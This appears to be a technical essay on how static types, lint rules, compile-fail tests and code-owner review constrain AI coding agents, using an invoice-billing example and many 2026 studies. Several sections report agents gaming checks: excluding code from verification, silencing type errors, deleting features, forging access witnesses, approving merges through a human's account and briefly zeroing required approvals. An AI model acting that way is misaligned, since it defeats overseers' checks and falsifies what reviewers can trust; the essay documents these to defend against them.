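Endoh, in *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, measured the cost of types in March 2026. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote a much simplified version of the version-control program Git. It first implemented four commands, then added four more. Endoh had it do this 20 times in each of 15 setups, which makes 600 runs. Two setups added a type checker to a dynamic language, meaning one that doesn't check types before the program runs. These are the averages for both phases together in eight of the setups:

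| Language | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | $0.36 | 73 s |
| Ruby with the type checker Steep | $0.84 | 187 s |
| Python | $0.38 | 75 s |
| Python with mypy | $0.57 | 125 s |
| JavaScript | $0.39 | 81 s |
| TypeScript | $0.62 | 133 s |
| Go | $0.50 | 102 s |
| Rust | $0.54 | 114 s |

Comparisons within a language are the most informative, because little changes apart from the types. Adding mypy raised the cost of the Python program by half and its length from 235 lines to 326. Steep more than doubled the cost in Ruby, perhaps because the model was trained on less code that uses Steep. The effect of types is harder to isolate across languages. Perl, Lua and Scheme are also dynamically typed, but each cost between $0.55 and $0.60, more than Rust.

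Endoh, who helps develop Ruby and warns readers about that bias, agrees that the task is small and that static types may be worthwhile in larger projects. Only three of the 600 runs failed their tests, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh suggested that the difficulty of such languages may add work for the AI. In one of the Rust failures, the agent claimed that the tests were wrong, which Endoh considered a hallucination.

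The agent seems to have been right. A programmer who later examined the benchmark's code found that one test looked for the finished program in the wrong folder. The first agent to work in Go worked around this by creating a link where the test expected the file, pointing to its own program. From then on, that test ran the Go program, whichever language it was supposed to be testing. The Rust programs were tested before the link existed and failed, but all of them passed when the programmer scored them against the correct file.

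Two other tests contained checks that could not fail. The agents could also read every test, and many of their programs passed without implementing large parts of the specification. These faults undermine the test results more than the costs, but a lower cost is not a real saving if the program leaves out half its features.

The same programmer then ran two larger tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in many languages. In the first, agents wrote a decoder for the compression format zstd from its published specification, without seeing the tests. At medium effort, the dynamic languages mostly did better and cost less. At the highest effort, the results were mixed, with a couple of static languages at the top. In the second test, agents wrote a version of Pandoc, which converts documents between formats. They could see some tests, but their score came from a separate hidden set. Again, neither static nor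 dynamic languages had a consistent advantage. Popular languages tended to do better than obscure ones.

Details that have little to do with typing can decide a language's score. At medium effort, 36 of the 40 zstd decoders in Clojure failed tests because the agents used a conversion that doesn't accept bytes above 127. The larger tests probably also contain errors. Their author had agents build them, fixed more than 100 errors in the process and expects that others remain.

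None of these tests used typestate or witnesses, and none measured the cost of maintaining the programs later, even though a protected type mostly benefits the next agent to work on the code. One agent wrote type annotations for the small version of Git in Python and mypy, but the test didn't include a later change by someone who didn't know the code's rules. In TypePilot, models did write protective types, but the study evaluated only the finished code. An extra $0.19 for a small program would be well worth paying if it prevented one customer from reading another's invoices, but no experiment shows how often protected types would prevent such a leak.

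### Stopping a mistake before the file is finished

All the feedback described so far arrives after the agent has written some code, but researchers have also tried applying the type checker while the model is still writing. A model produces code one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. In type-constrained decoding, this software rejects any token after which the program could no longer pass the type checker.

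*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for TypeScript. In one example, the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number, but `parseInt` needs a string. An ordinary compiler can't help because the program is incomplete. The system searches for ways to get from a number to a string, finds that `num.toString()` would work, and so allows `.toString()`. It rejects `, 10)`, which would pass the number itself.

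In tests with six open models on two sets of short programming exercises, the method cut the number of programs that failed to compile by 75% on one set and 52% on the other. The share of correct programs rose by only 3.5% in relative terms when the models wrote new code, but by 37% when they repaired code that didn't compile.

This work is also the source of the popular statistic that 94% of compilation errors in AI-written code were type errors. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* reports it and invites readers to imagine their projects without 94% of their failures. But the figure covers only compilation errors, so it doesn't measure how many bugs a type checker prevents. It means that when these models wrote TypeScript that didn't compile, the cause was usually a type error and rarely a syntax error such as a missing bracket.

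*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on the same six models and got the opposite result. In nearly every setting, the models produced correct programs more often without constraints. For example, Qwen-2.5 32B solved 82.3% of one set of exercises without constraints and 72.3% with them.

The difference probably comes from how the two groups used the constraints. The system supports only part of TypeScript, so it also rejects some valid code, such as a call to a function defined further down. The model then has to continue with code to which it assigns a low probability, and sometimes produces rambling output until it runs out of time. Mündler and colleagues avoided much of this by applying the constraints only when an unconstrained attempt had failed to compile, whereas Biagiola and colleagues applied them to every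 program.

The parts of TypeScript that the system doesn't support include imports and user-defined types, so it can't handle `TenantId` or `TenantAccess`. It also needs the model's probabilities for every token, which the companies behind the leading models generally don't provide.

A newer method avoids both problems. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, use the ordinary Rust compiler and send it unfinished code. Since the compiler accepts only complete programs, a tool they call a sealor first closes whatever is open. Suppose a model is writing the export and has just finished the line with the missing membership check. The sealor would turn the unfinished function into something like this:

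```rust
fn export_invoices(request: &Request) -> Result<Spreadsheet, Error> {
    let tenant = TenantId::parse(request.param("tenant"))?;
    let invoices = list_invoices(&tenant);
    hole()  // added by the sealor
}
```

The function `hole` claims to return whatever type the surrounding code needs. It would crash if anybody ran it, but the sealed program exists only for the compiler to check. The process then works as follows:

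1. The compiler reports that `list_invoices` expected a `TenantAccess`.
2. The tool matches the error to the corresponding line of the unfinished code and stops the model.
3. The model receives its own unfinished code with the error and starts again.

Some errors in unfinished code aren't real mistakes. The model may call a function before defining it, so the tool holds back errors of this kind until the file is complete. Unlike type-constrained decoding, the method explains errors to the model and lets it change earlier lines. It also works with commercial models, because it needs only the text as the model produces it.

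Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on two tasks. One was translating C libraries into Rust, using 20 projects that strong models had failed to translate without feedback. The other was writing 30 small programs with libraries whose functions had recently changed. Averaged over all the models and both tasks, the results were:

| | Programs that did not compile | Programs that passed their tests |
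|---|---|---|
| No compiler feedback | 65.9% | 26.4% |
| Feedback after each complete attempt | 20.7% | 59.5% |
| Feedback while the model writes as well | 13.1% | 63.0% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary feedback after each attempt, which coding agents already use. Part of that improvement came from overcoming an obstacle that Rust itself creates, since a program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests. Feedback while the model was writing added a few points on average, but helped some models much more than others. The share of correct translations rose from 39.9% to 53.9% with Kimi K2.7, and from 61.0% to 62.3% with Claude Opus 4.8.

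The earlier feedback also saved time. Compared with writing the code without any feedback, checking only after each complete attempt added 233 seconds on average, while checking during writing as well added 135. In half of the cases, the tool detected an error within three lines of its location, whereas a check of the finished file came 89 lines later. The reports also listed fewer errors, an average of 5.5 instead of 13.8, because the model hadn't yet written more code that depended on the mistake.

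The task with the changed libraries resembles work in a project with protected types, because the model is used to calling a function one way and the compiler reports that the function now needs something else. More than half of the errors that the tool caught early in this task were mismatched types or the wrong number of arguments, the same errors that `list_invoices` produces when an agent forgets the membership check. Ordinary compiler feedback raised the average share of correct programs in this task from 28% to 69%, and feedback during writing raised it to 74%. This shows that models can learn a new signature from an error. However, the test included no types designed to enforce a project's rules, so it doesn't show that models would choose the right repair over a shortcut or a way to silence the error.

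The extra benefit may be smaller in everyday work on an existing codebase. The models in this experiment wrote whole files, so a mistake near the top could spoil hundreds of lines. An agent that changes ten lines and then runs the compiler gets feedback almost as early.

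## How agents get round the types, and how to close the gaps

An agent that has to make the build pass can either fix its code or weaken the check. In tests by Sternfeld and colleagues, one model excluded its own functions from verification. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) analyses 547 confirmed failures of coding agents and finds that the agents tend to put appearing to succeed ahead of executing correctly. The most serious failures happened during ordinary tasks, with no attacker involved.

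### Three kinds of shortcut

Suppose an agent is writing a monthly job that emails each tenant a list of its unpaid invoices. `list_invoices` needs a `TenantAccess`, but nobody is logged in when the job runs, so the agent has no user to pass to `check_access`. The best solution is probably a separate witness for scheduled jobs, which somebody has to design. Three quicker ones also compile:

```rust
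// Switch checking off: reinterpret any two ids as a witness
let access: TenantAccess = unsafe { std::mem::transmute((user, tenant)) };

// Fill the gap: use an administrator who belongs to every tenant
let access = check_access(&UserId::parse("usr_00000001")?, &tenant).unwrap();

// Change the type: add a public function `new` to the module `access`
let access = TenantAccess::new(user, tenant);
```

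TypeScript has other ways to switch off checking besides casts with `as`. A value of type `any` fits almost every parameter. The operator `!` asserts that a value isn't missing. The comments `@ts-ignore` and `@ts-expect-error` silence all errors on the next line.

Changing the type does the most damage to witnesses and typestate. A cast affects one expression, and a reviewer can find it by searching for `unsafe` or `as TenantAccess`. Adding a public constructor affects every function that accepts a `TenantAccess`. Those functions still compile unchanged, but having a `TenantAccess` no longer shows that anyone checked membership. The next agent looking for a way to get a `TenantAccess` will find `new`, which is easier to call than `check_access` because it never fails.

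Typestate can also fail without a compiler error. If an agent moves `pay` from the `impl` block for approved invoices to the one for all states, the service can pay drafts. If it adds a conversion from `Invoice<Draft>` to `Invoice<Approved>`, every function that requires approval will accept an invoice nobody has approved. An ordinary newtype loses less protection, since even a wrapper that any code can construct catches swapped ids.

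### How often agents write `any`

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared how agents and people use TypeScript's types. Its data came from a collection of GitHub pull requests described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It included 33,596 requests by five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) and 5,080 by people.

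Lee and colleagues first narrowed these down by searching titles, descriptions and changed lines for signs of TypeScript types, which left 1,083 requests by agents and 655 by people. Then one instance of GPT-4o judged whether each request really involved types, and a second reviewed the decision. This left 545 by agents and 269 by people. To test the method, two researchers labelled 50 requests by hand. The text search had found 85% of the relevant ones, and the GPT-4o step made no mistakes.

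Agents added `any` 2.16 times per request on average, while people added it 0.24 times. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect size (Cohen's d) is 0.32, which is usually considered small. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, so the standard deviation here must be about (2.16 − 0.24) / 0.32 = 6, nearly three times the agents' average. Probably a few requests added `any` many times and most added it rarely or never.

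Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it, while Cursor added about 2.5 for each one it removed. All five agents used a wider range of advanced type features than people did, with between 5.5 and 6.7 different ones per request compared with 2.7. These included casts and `!`, but also features that make code safer.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the work that agents and people did. The averages are per request, not per line, so a larger request can contain more uses of `any`. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) shows that 43% of the agents' requests in the full collection added features and 24% fixed bugs. A new feature usually needs more new type declarations than a bug fix, and people may have had a different mix of tasks. The agents' requests also date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to *Code Change Characteristics and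 Description Alignment* (2026), so the models behind them are several generations older than today's.

Lee and colleagues conclude that agents "prioritize compilation success over long-term type soundness". Their counts don't show why an agent wrote `any`. typescript-eslint's documentation for its lint rule *no explicit any* lists some good reasons for using it, such as a library that comes without types or a project still moving to TypeScript.

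Among the requests that projects either accepted or rejected, they accepted 52% of the agents' and 91% of people's. Lee and colleagues compare acceptance as a share of all requests, which was 45.8% for agents and 25.3% for people, and take the difference as a sign that type problems may get through review more easily when agents write the code. But those shares include requests with neither outcome, which made up 72% of people's requests. Projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' requests and 2.6% of people's.

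### Suppressions that give a reason

Banning every suppression comment is rarely practical in an old codebase. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) presents a system that permits them under supervision. The system adds types to old JavaScript projects in comments that the TypeScript compiler can read. When the agent can't fix a type error without changing what the program does, it inserts `@ts-expect-error` with a label. If the error points to a bug, the label flags it for human review. If the code is valid but TypeScript can't express it, the label explains why.

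After each edit, a hook converts the code to plain JavaScript, which removes the types, and compares the result with the JavaScript from the original program. If the two differ, the edit may have changed the program's behaviour, so the hook alerts the agent. This check works even in projects without tests.

Pohle tried the system on two commercial codebases with 81,000 lines in total. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, it dealt with all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25, a job that had taken an experienced developer a working day. It silenced many of the errors rather than fixing them, leaving about 409 suppressions. Pohle classed 383 of these as necessary and 26 as avoidable. Some of the avoidable ones arose because the agent had silenced a bug's effects in several places instead of marking its source. Pohle has built only the first of three planned phases, and the later ones will turn on stricter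 checks.

In the billing service, the comparison would catch an agent that deletes a check or adds a default value, because both change the JavaScript. It would miss an agent that writes the cast `"42" as TenantId` or removes `private` from a constructor, because the compiler strips casts and `private` along with the types. It also suits only tasks that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

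### Banning the escape hatches

A TypeScript project should first turn on the compiler's `strict` setting. Without it, `listInvoices(null)` compiles, because `null` fits every type. Dubinin's *The Best Agent Prompt Is a Lint Error* recommends further flags, including one that makes the compiler treat `users[0]` as possibly missing.

No compiler flag forbids an explicit `any`, so the project also needs lint rules. typescript-eslint, a set of rules for the lint tool ESLint, covers the main escape hatches:

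- `no-explicit-any` reports the word `any` in the code.
- `no-unsafe-assignment` and its relatives report values of type `any` from elsewhere, such as the result of `JSON.parse`.
- `no-unsafe-type-assertion` reports casts to a narrower type. As typescript-eslint's *no-unsafe-type-assertion* explains, casts to a broader type are safe. The rule therefore rejects `"42" as TenantId` but accepts a cast from `TenantId` to `string`.
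- `ban-ts-comment` reports suppression comments. Klocwork's *JS.TS.BAN.TS.COMMENT* describes an option that allows them only with a description.

These rules should produce errors, not warnings. Dubinin writes that "a warning is a suggestion", which an agent may ignore, but still sets the rule against `any` to a warning.

An agent can switch off a lint rule with a comment, and typescript-eslint recommends such comments for special cases. ESLint can be set to ignore them, but the project must then list its exceptions in the configuration file. The smart constructor of `TenantId`, for example, needs an exception because it can't work without a cast. The project must also keep the agent from editing the configuration file.

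In Rust, the line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a package makes the compiler reject all unsafe code in it, including the `transmute` above. Unlike `deny`, `forbid` can't be overridden further down in the code. But it doesn't cover the package's dependencies, and an agent can delete the line. Projects that need some unsafe code can track how much they have. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) gives its agents a tool that counts the word `unsafe` in each file after an edit.

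### Dummy values, swallowed errors and deleted features

Protected types are fairly good at preventing dummy values. As long as `TenantAccess` has no default value and no public constructor, an agent can't make up a placeholder for it. But the agent can still fake an input, like the administrator's id in the monthly job, or hide a failure. For example, if `check_access` refuses a request and the agent's code returns an empty list instead of an error, the user sees a tenant with no invoices.

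Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, used an automatic scanner to look for such patterns in 955 files from agents' pull requests and 955 similar files by people. Errors that the code swallowed or handled too broadly were more common in the agents' files, with 263 findings compared with 185. Fallback values were about equally common (33 and 35), as were return values that blur the difference between "nothing found" and "failed" (30 and 32). So the study supports the suspicion about swallowed errors, but not about dummy values in general. The comparison can't test Parris's suggestion that training rewards programs that keep running. The agents' files come from the same collection that Lee and colleagues used.

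Current agents also get rid of problems by deleting code. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) had Claude Code review and fix 25 pull requests with planted rule violations, such as a database module that imports a web page's code. In 44 of 125 runs, the largest model, Claude Fable 5.1, removed the violation by deleting or emptying a file that the pull request had added, which also removed at least part of the new feature. The number fell to 17 when a commercial checker reported the violations, and to zero when the checker also reported deleted files. Wynter works for the company that sells the checker. The agents had no compiler and couldn't run tests, so they may have deleted more than they would in normal work.

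The check for deleted files missed smaller deletions. In 21 repairs of Python code, the agent kept the file but removed a validator. The planted violation was a forbidden import in the same part of the code, and deleting the validator was one way to remove that import.

Lint rules can ban empty error handlers, Rust's `todo!()` and particular methods such as `unwrap_or_default`, but they can't distinguish a dummy value from a sensible one. For example, an empty list is correct for a tenant with no invoices. The project therefore also needs tests of failure cases, such as a test that a user who isn't a member gets an error instead of an empty list.

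### Protecting the type's definition

One of Wynter's pull requests made a function's new parameter mandatory but didn't update four calls. Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 gave the parameter a default value in every run, so the old calls worked again. That was a reasonable repair for an ordinary parameter, but if the parameter is a witness, a default makes the membership check optional.

The project can make such edits harder by moving the trusted module into its own package. In Rust, code in a submodule can use its parent's private fields, so an agent that adds a file under `access` can create a `TenantAccess` without changing any existing definition. Code in another package can't use those fields, and it can't add methods directly to `Invoice<Draft>` either. A separate package protects less in TypeScript, where any code can still cast.

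If the agent can edit every package in the repository, the boundary only ensures that a change to the type appears in a known folder. A person then has to review that folder. On GitHub, a project can list the required reviewers in a code-owners file:

```text
# the trusted packages
/crates/access/     @dana @amir
/crates/invoices/   @dana @amir
# lint settings and dependencies
/Cargo.toml         @dana @amir
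# build scripts and this file
/.github/           @dana @amir
```

The build scripts belong on the list because an agent can remove the type checker from the build. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied agents' pull requests that changed both a program and its build or deployment files. Between 43% and 56% of them were merged without review, typically within about half an hour. The data are from June and July 2025, and not all of these pull requests changed a check. But one that does change a check only has to pass the altered version, so the paper recommends access controls for particular folders.

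The reviewer also has to be a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, in the projects it examines, 57.6% of reviewed pull requests from agents had comments only from other agents and 8.1% had comments only from people, although people may have read some requests without commenting.

Even a rule that requires approval can fail if agents use people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this at Bashi AI, a fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October 2026, every change to the main branch needed approval from somebody other than its author. Not counting automatic dependency updates, there were 263 merges in the following two weeks, and all had this approval. In 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account, and the records don't show whether Manji or the agent had made the decision.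 Before the rule became permanent, agents had also switched it off. One script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a change and restored the setting ten seconds later.

Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, listing only people as code owners, and allowing only people to change the protection settings. These measures don't ensure that reviewers read carefully. One of Bashi's engineers said they usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line". If the trusted package is small, reviewers can at least realistically read every line of it.

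### An agent makes the constructor public

Suppose the agent with the monthly job opens the `access` package and makes both fields of the witness public:

```rust
pub struct TenantAccess {
    pub user: UserId,
    pub tenant: TenantId,
}
```

Any code can now construct `TenantAccess { user, tenant }`. The program compiles, and the edit contains no unsafe code, cast or suppression, so the lint rules don't flag it. The ordinary tests also pass, because `check_access` still works.

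A compile-fail test catches the change. It contains a program that breaks a rule, and it passes only if the compiler rejects that program. In Rust, the library trybuild runs such tests:

```rust
// tests/fail/forge_access.rs
use access::TenantAccess;
use ids::{TenantId, UserId};

fn forge(user: UserId, tenant: TenantId) -> TenantAccess {
    TenantAccess { user, tenant }
}
fn main() {}

// tests/compile_fail.rs
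#[test]
fn nobody_can_forge_access() {
    trybuild::TestCases::new().compile_fail("tests/fail/forge_access.rs");
}
```

With private fields, the compiler rejects `forge` and the test passes. After the agent's edit, `forge` compiles and the test fails, so the agent learns that it has broken a rule. TypeScript needs no extra library for this. typescript-eslint's *Avoiding anys with Linting and TypeScript* points out that `@ts-expect-error` causes an error itself when there is nothing to suppress:

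```ts
// @ts-expect-error: only checkAccess may create a TenantAccess
new TenantAccess(user, tenant);
```

A compile-fail test covers only the mistakes that somebody thought of. If the agent leaves the fields private and adds a public function `new`, `forge` still doesn't compile, so the test passes. A structural test like the one suggested for `money.ts` would catch the added function, because it compares what the package exports with a stored list.

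| Measure | Public fields | New public function |
|---|---|---|
| `forbid(unsafe_code)` and lint rules against escape hatches | Miss it | Miss it |
| Ordinary tests | Miss it | Miss it |
| The compile-fail test above | Catches it | Misses it |
| Stored list of public items | Catches it | Catches it |
| Required review of the package | Catches it if the reviewer notices | Catches it if the reviewer notices |

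Catching a faulty change inside `check_access` still takes an ordinary test with a user who isn't a member, or an attentive reviewer.

A compile-fail test can also pass for the wrong reason. If someone renames `TenantAccess`, `forge` fails to compile because the old name no longer exists, whether or not the fields are private. trybuild guards against this by comparing the compiler's message with a stored copy. `@ts-expect-error` accepts any error, so a TypeScript project should add a similar program that must compile.

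Finally, an agent that can edit the package can also delete the test or update the list. The test and the list should therefore be in the folder where people have to review changes. A deleted test is easier to notice there than the word `pub` added in front of two fields.

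## Rules that types express badly or not at all

An agent's code can use every type correctly and still break a rule, rely on facts outside the program, or follow a rule that is wrong or out of date.

### Code that compiles and approves the wrong invoice

Suppose a page lists three draft invoices, and a manager clicks the Approve button next to the second. An agent wrote the code behind the button:

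```rust
let invoice = load_drafts(&access)?.remove(0); // always the first draft
let approval = Approval::record(&user, &invoice);
let approved = invoice.approve(&approval);
```

The id and total in the `Approval` match those of the invoice, because both come from the first draft. The service can now pay an invoice that the manager never looked at, and a test with a single draft still passes.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limit in a system that relies heavily on types. LACUNA's agents act by writing code inside a running program, whereas coding agents edit source files. A developer might write `agent[Invoice[Approved]]("approve the March invoice from Miller Ltd")`, where the type in square brackets is the kind of value the program needs at that point. A language model writes Scala code for the task, and the compiler checks it as if a programmer had written it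 there. If the compiler finds an error anywhere in the code, none of it runs, and the model tries again with the error message.

On a set of difficult research questions, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the code that DeepSeek-v4-flash wrote, and the model needed an average of 0.7 retries per question, but it answered only 27.1% of the questions correctly. On 392 customer-service tasks, the same model solved 76.0% with LACUNA and 90.0% as an ordinary agent that called the same tools directly. Zhao and colleagues call these results "on par", but a gap of 14 percentage points seems too large for that description.

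Zhao and colleagues state that "well-typed is not correct". Code that compiles can still use the wrong algorithm, call the wrong tool or return a plausible but wrong value. Only a compiler error triggers a retry, so retrying doesn't help with such mistakes. They therefore still consider human review or tests necessary.

### Facts outside the program

Suppose each tenant can set a monthly budget that the service must not exceed. A tenant with a $1,000 budget has two approved invoices for $600 each. Two requests arrive at the same moment, one for each invoice. For each request, the service adds up the month's payments, finds that the tenant has spent nothing, and pays the invoice.

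A witness called `WithinBudget` wouldn't prevent this, because a witness can go stale as soon as the program creates it. The database has to check the budget and reserve the money in one step:

```sql
UPDATE budgets SET spent = spent + 600
WHERE tenant_id = 'ten_00000017' AND spent + 600 <= monthly_limit;
```

The type system can still make sure that every payment goes through the function that runs this update.

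The compiler also can't check some facts outside the database, because they can change after the build. For example, a supplier may change its bank account after the approval, an exchange rate may expire at midnight, or the bank may treat a repeated request as a second payment.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026) calls the difference between the assumed and the real environment the model gap. Even a formal proof can't close this gap, because it covers only the conditions that somebody included. In one example, an agent made a data store six times faster and passed every test, but the store no longer kept the data. The benchmark used predictable values, so the agent's code regenerated them on request. The paper recommends a run-time monitor for each important assumption, with a response that people have chosen in advance. The billing service could compare its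 payments with the bank's statement every hour and pause all payments if the two differ.

An agent can also make its own wrong assumptions. In *SafeJIT* (2026), agents verified an engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. The agent that wrote the proofs also wrote the model of how a process behaves, and two bugs in that model went unnoticed. *SafeJIT* reports that having a different agent try to disprove the verification claim was effective and took few resources.

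### When the encoded rule is wrong

Suppose an employee enters an invoice from a relative's company and then approves it, which satisfies rule 3. The code compiles, and the service pays the invoice. The employer had always meant for a second person to approve it, but nobody put that requirement into the `Approval` type.

If the law requires half a cent to round up, `roundAmount` is wrong, and `RoundedAmount` forces every agent to use it. The types make the error easier to fix, since correcting one function corrects every fee, but the compiler doesn't detect the error. Existing tests may also miss it, because tests "verify that code does what it did before", according to Jenn Cooper, a chief technology officer quoted in *Link* (2026).

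It might seem sensible to let an agent write the rules, since agents are good at producing formal code. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested this with 500 real bug reports from Python projects. For each one, they prepared a formal specification, a precise statement of what the repaired code must do. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to fix the bugs under different conditions:

| What the model had | Fixes that passed the hidden tests |
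|---|---|
| The bug report | 85.0% |
| The bug report and a tool for verifying code against a specification it wrote itself | 84.8% |
| The bug report, the same tool and a correct specification | 95.1% |

The last two figures are averages over three verification tools. A correct specification helped partly by showing the model which functions to change, but 6.9 percentage points of the gain remained after accounting for that.

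In a separate test, only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too little of the required behaviour. The approval rule has the same fault. A witness is much simpler than these specifications, so agents may do better with types. But people should at least check that a type covers the whole rule.

### When a new feature conflicts with an old rule

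Suppose the company wants the service to pay phone and electricity bills under $50 automatically. Rule 3 forbids this, and the company has three options:

- **Drop the feature.** Somebody continues to approve every bill.
- **Bend the rule.** A nightly job creates an `Approval` for each small bill in an administrator's name.
- **Redesign the rule.** A manager approves a supplier in advance, up to a monthly limit, and `pay` also accepts this `StandingApproval`.

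The right choice depends on things that aren't in the code, such as what the company's auditors accept. *User-Guided Evolution* (2026) argues more generally that even capable agents can't settle such questions alone, because they have only partial knowledge.

If rule 3 is only a comment, an agent can add the feature without anyone noticing the conflict. With typestate, the agent gets an error when it tries to pay a draft. That is an advantage, but the agent has a task to finish and may bend the rule to make the code compile. This can be worse than having no type, because the database would falsely record that an administrator approved hundreds of bills, and the auditors and later code would rely on that record.

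Strict types make an agent ask a person for a decision only if working around the types is harder than asking. If only a reviewed package can create an `Approval`, the agent has to propose a change to that package, and a person sees it. If any code can pass an administrator's id to the function behind the Approve button, the agent can approve an invoice without asking, and people may never learn that there was a choice. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* cites research arguing that agents already make architectural decisions that nobody reviews. The project can also add a sentence to the error message or the instruction file, such as "If nobody can approve the invoice, stop and ask."

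Types are more clearly useful after people have chosen a redesign. If they change what `pay` requires, the compiler lists every caller that needs an update. The programmer who started the Scala thread *Type signatures as the human-AI contract* often rewrites production systems and considers this a benefit because no affected code gets missed. But the program won't compile until the agent has updated every caller, which is acceptable if a rule changes every few years but a nuisance if it changes every month.

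### Which tests the types replace

The same programmer argues that expressive types make some unit tests redundant. In Python, a function that divides one whole number by another needs a comment warning callers about zero, a check that raises an error, and a test of that check. In Scala, the divisor can have the type `NonZeroInt`, which in the programmer's view makes all three unnecessary. An agent then has less code to read and maintain in later sessions.

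Another participant replies that passing tests make almost no work for agents, which don't read them until they fail. In this participant's experience, agents also write good Python if they have thorough tests. The two agree that a failed test takes more work to deal with than a type error, because the agent has to read the test, work out what it was checking and find the fault. They also agree that types don't catch everything. If several steps take and return the same type, an agent can leave one out or apply it twice, and the code still compiles.

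The division example slightly overstates the benefit of types, because the code that creates a `NonZeroInt` still has to reject zero and needs a test. One test of that constructor replaces a zero test for every function that divides.

In the billing service, the types remove the need to test that each report rejects a user without access, or that each payment button rejects a draft. Tests still need to check that `check_access` rejects someone who isn't a member, that `roundAmount` turns 12.5 cents into 12, and that clicking the second of three invoices approves the second.

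Even thorough tests check only the inputs that somebody chose. In *SWE-Proof*, 85.0% of the model's fixes passed the hidden tests when the model had only the bug report. Other language models then searched for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the developers' own. They found no such input for 58.2% of the 500 bugs. Nearly a third of the fixes that had passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input, though some of these differences may be harmless.

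Property-based tests cover more inputs. A developer states a property, such as "the refunds for a payment never add up to more than the payment", and a library checks it on thousands of random inputs. Agents are fairly good at writing such tests. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), agents' tests of ten programs revealed 65 new bugs that the maintainers confirmed. The best agent in *PBT-Bench* (2026) found 83% of the bugs that researchers planted in Python libraries. However, 78% of the tests in the first study used properties stated in the documentation, so agents may do less well with a project's unwritten rules.

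### Run-time checks and lint rules

Run-time checks can use any information the program has, including the current time and the database, so they suit the monthly budget and the rule that the approver must be a second person. An agent can omit these checks unless a constructor or a guarded operation calls them.

Lint rules suit restrictions on how code looks or where it is. *The Constraint Escalation Ladder* (Phoenix, 2026) ranks them below types, safe library functions, run-time checks and tests, partly because agents can learn to satisfy a rule's wording while missing its purpose. Lint rules also can't determine whether a new component takes over another's job. Sharma uses a language model to judge such cases, and this check only produces warnings.

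Lint rules also need upkeep. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* says teams often neglected such checks because someone had to keep dealing with the warnings. It suggests that agents may make this upkeep more practical. Phoenix recommends reviewing the rules every two weeks and considering whether to remove any that haven't reported a problem in four weeks.

### Refinement types, dependent types and proofs

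A refinement type adds a logical condition to an ordinary type. In Liquid Haskell, the condition goes into a special comment:

```haskell
{-@ refund :: p:Payment -> {a:Int | 0 < a && a <= amount p} -> Refund @-}
refund :: Payment -> Int -> Refund
```

The refund `a` must be more than zero and no more than the payment `p`. At every call, an automatic solver tries to prove this. If the amount comes from a web form, the solver can't prove anything about it until the code has compared it with the payment. This type covers one refund at a time, so two $60 refunds on a $100 payment are still possible.

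Dependent types go further, because a type can refer to any value. *The Specification Spectrum* gives the example of matrix multiplication, where the compiler can require the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. In full verification, a programmer states everything that matters about a program's behaviour and proves that the code satisfies it.

Agents have become much better at writing verified programs. In TypePilot, models from before 2025 couldn't reliably write even three simple ones. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works in Dafny, a language with a built-in solver. When given a program and specification that lacked only hints for the solver, the agent supplied enough of them in 92.7% of 782 cases. When it had to write the program too, it succeeded on 56.4% of 250 competition problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt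 by GPT-5.5.

Their results also show how much a specification can leave out. Of the 52 medium-difficulty programs that the agent verified, only six passed the competition's own tests. The other 46 used too much time or memory, which the specifications didn't limit. Part of the slowness came from translating the programs into Python.

Whole codebases are harder to verify. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents 90 minutes to write and verify each of 43 small codebases in Lean. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the required properties but completed only 27 codebases. It mostly failed on properties that depend on many parts of the code. For 14% of the properties it didn't prove, the graders rejected its attempt as cheating. Newer models would probably do better.

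With more time and human guidance, agents can verify much larger systems. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel. The work took 102 days, produced 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, and uncovered 11 bugs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach themselves, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as the paper. The proof doesn't cover whether one process can read another's data, which is the closest kernel property to rule 2.

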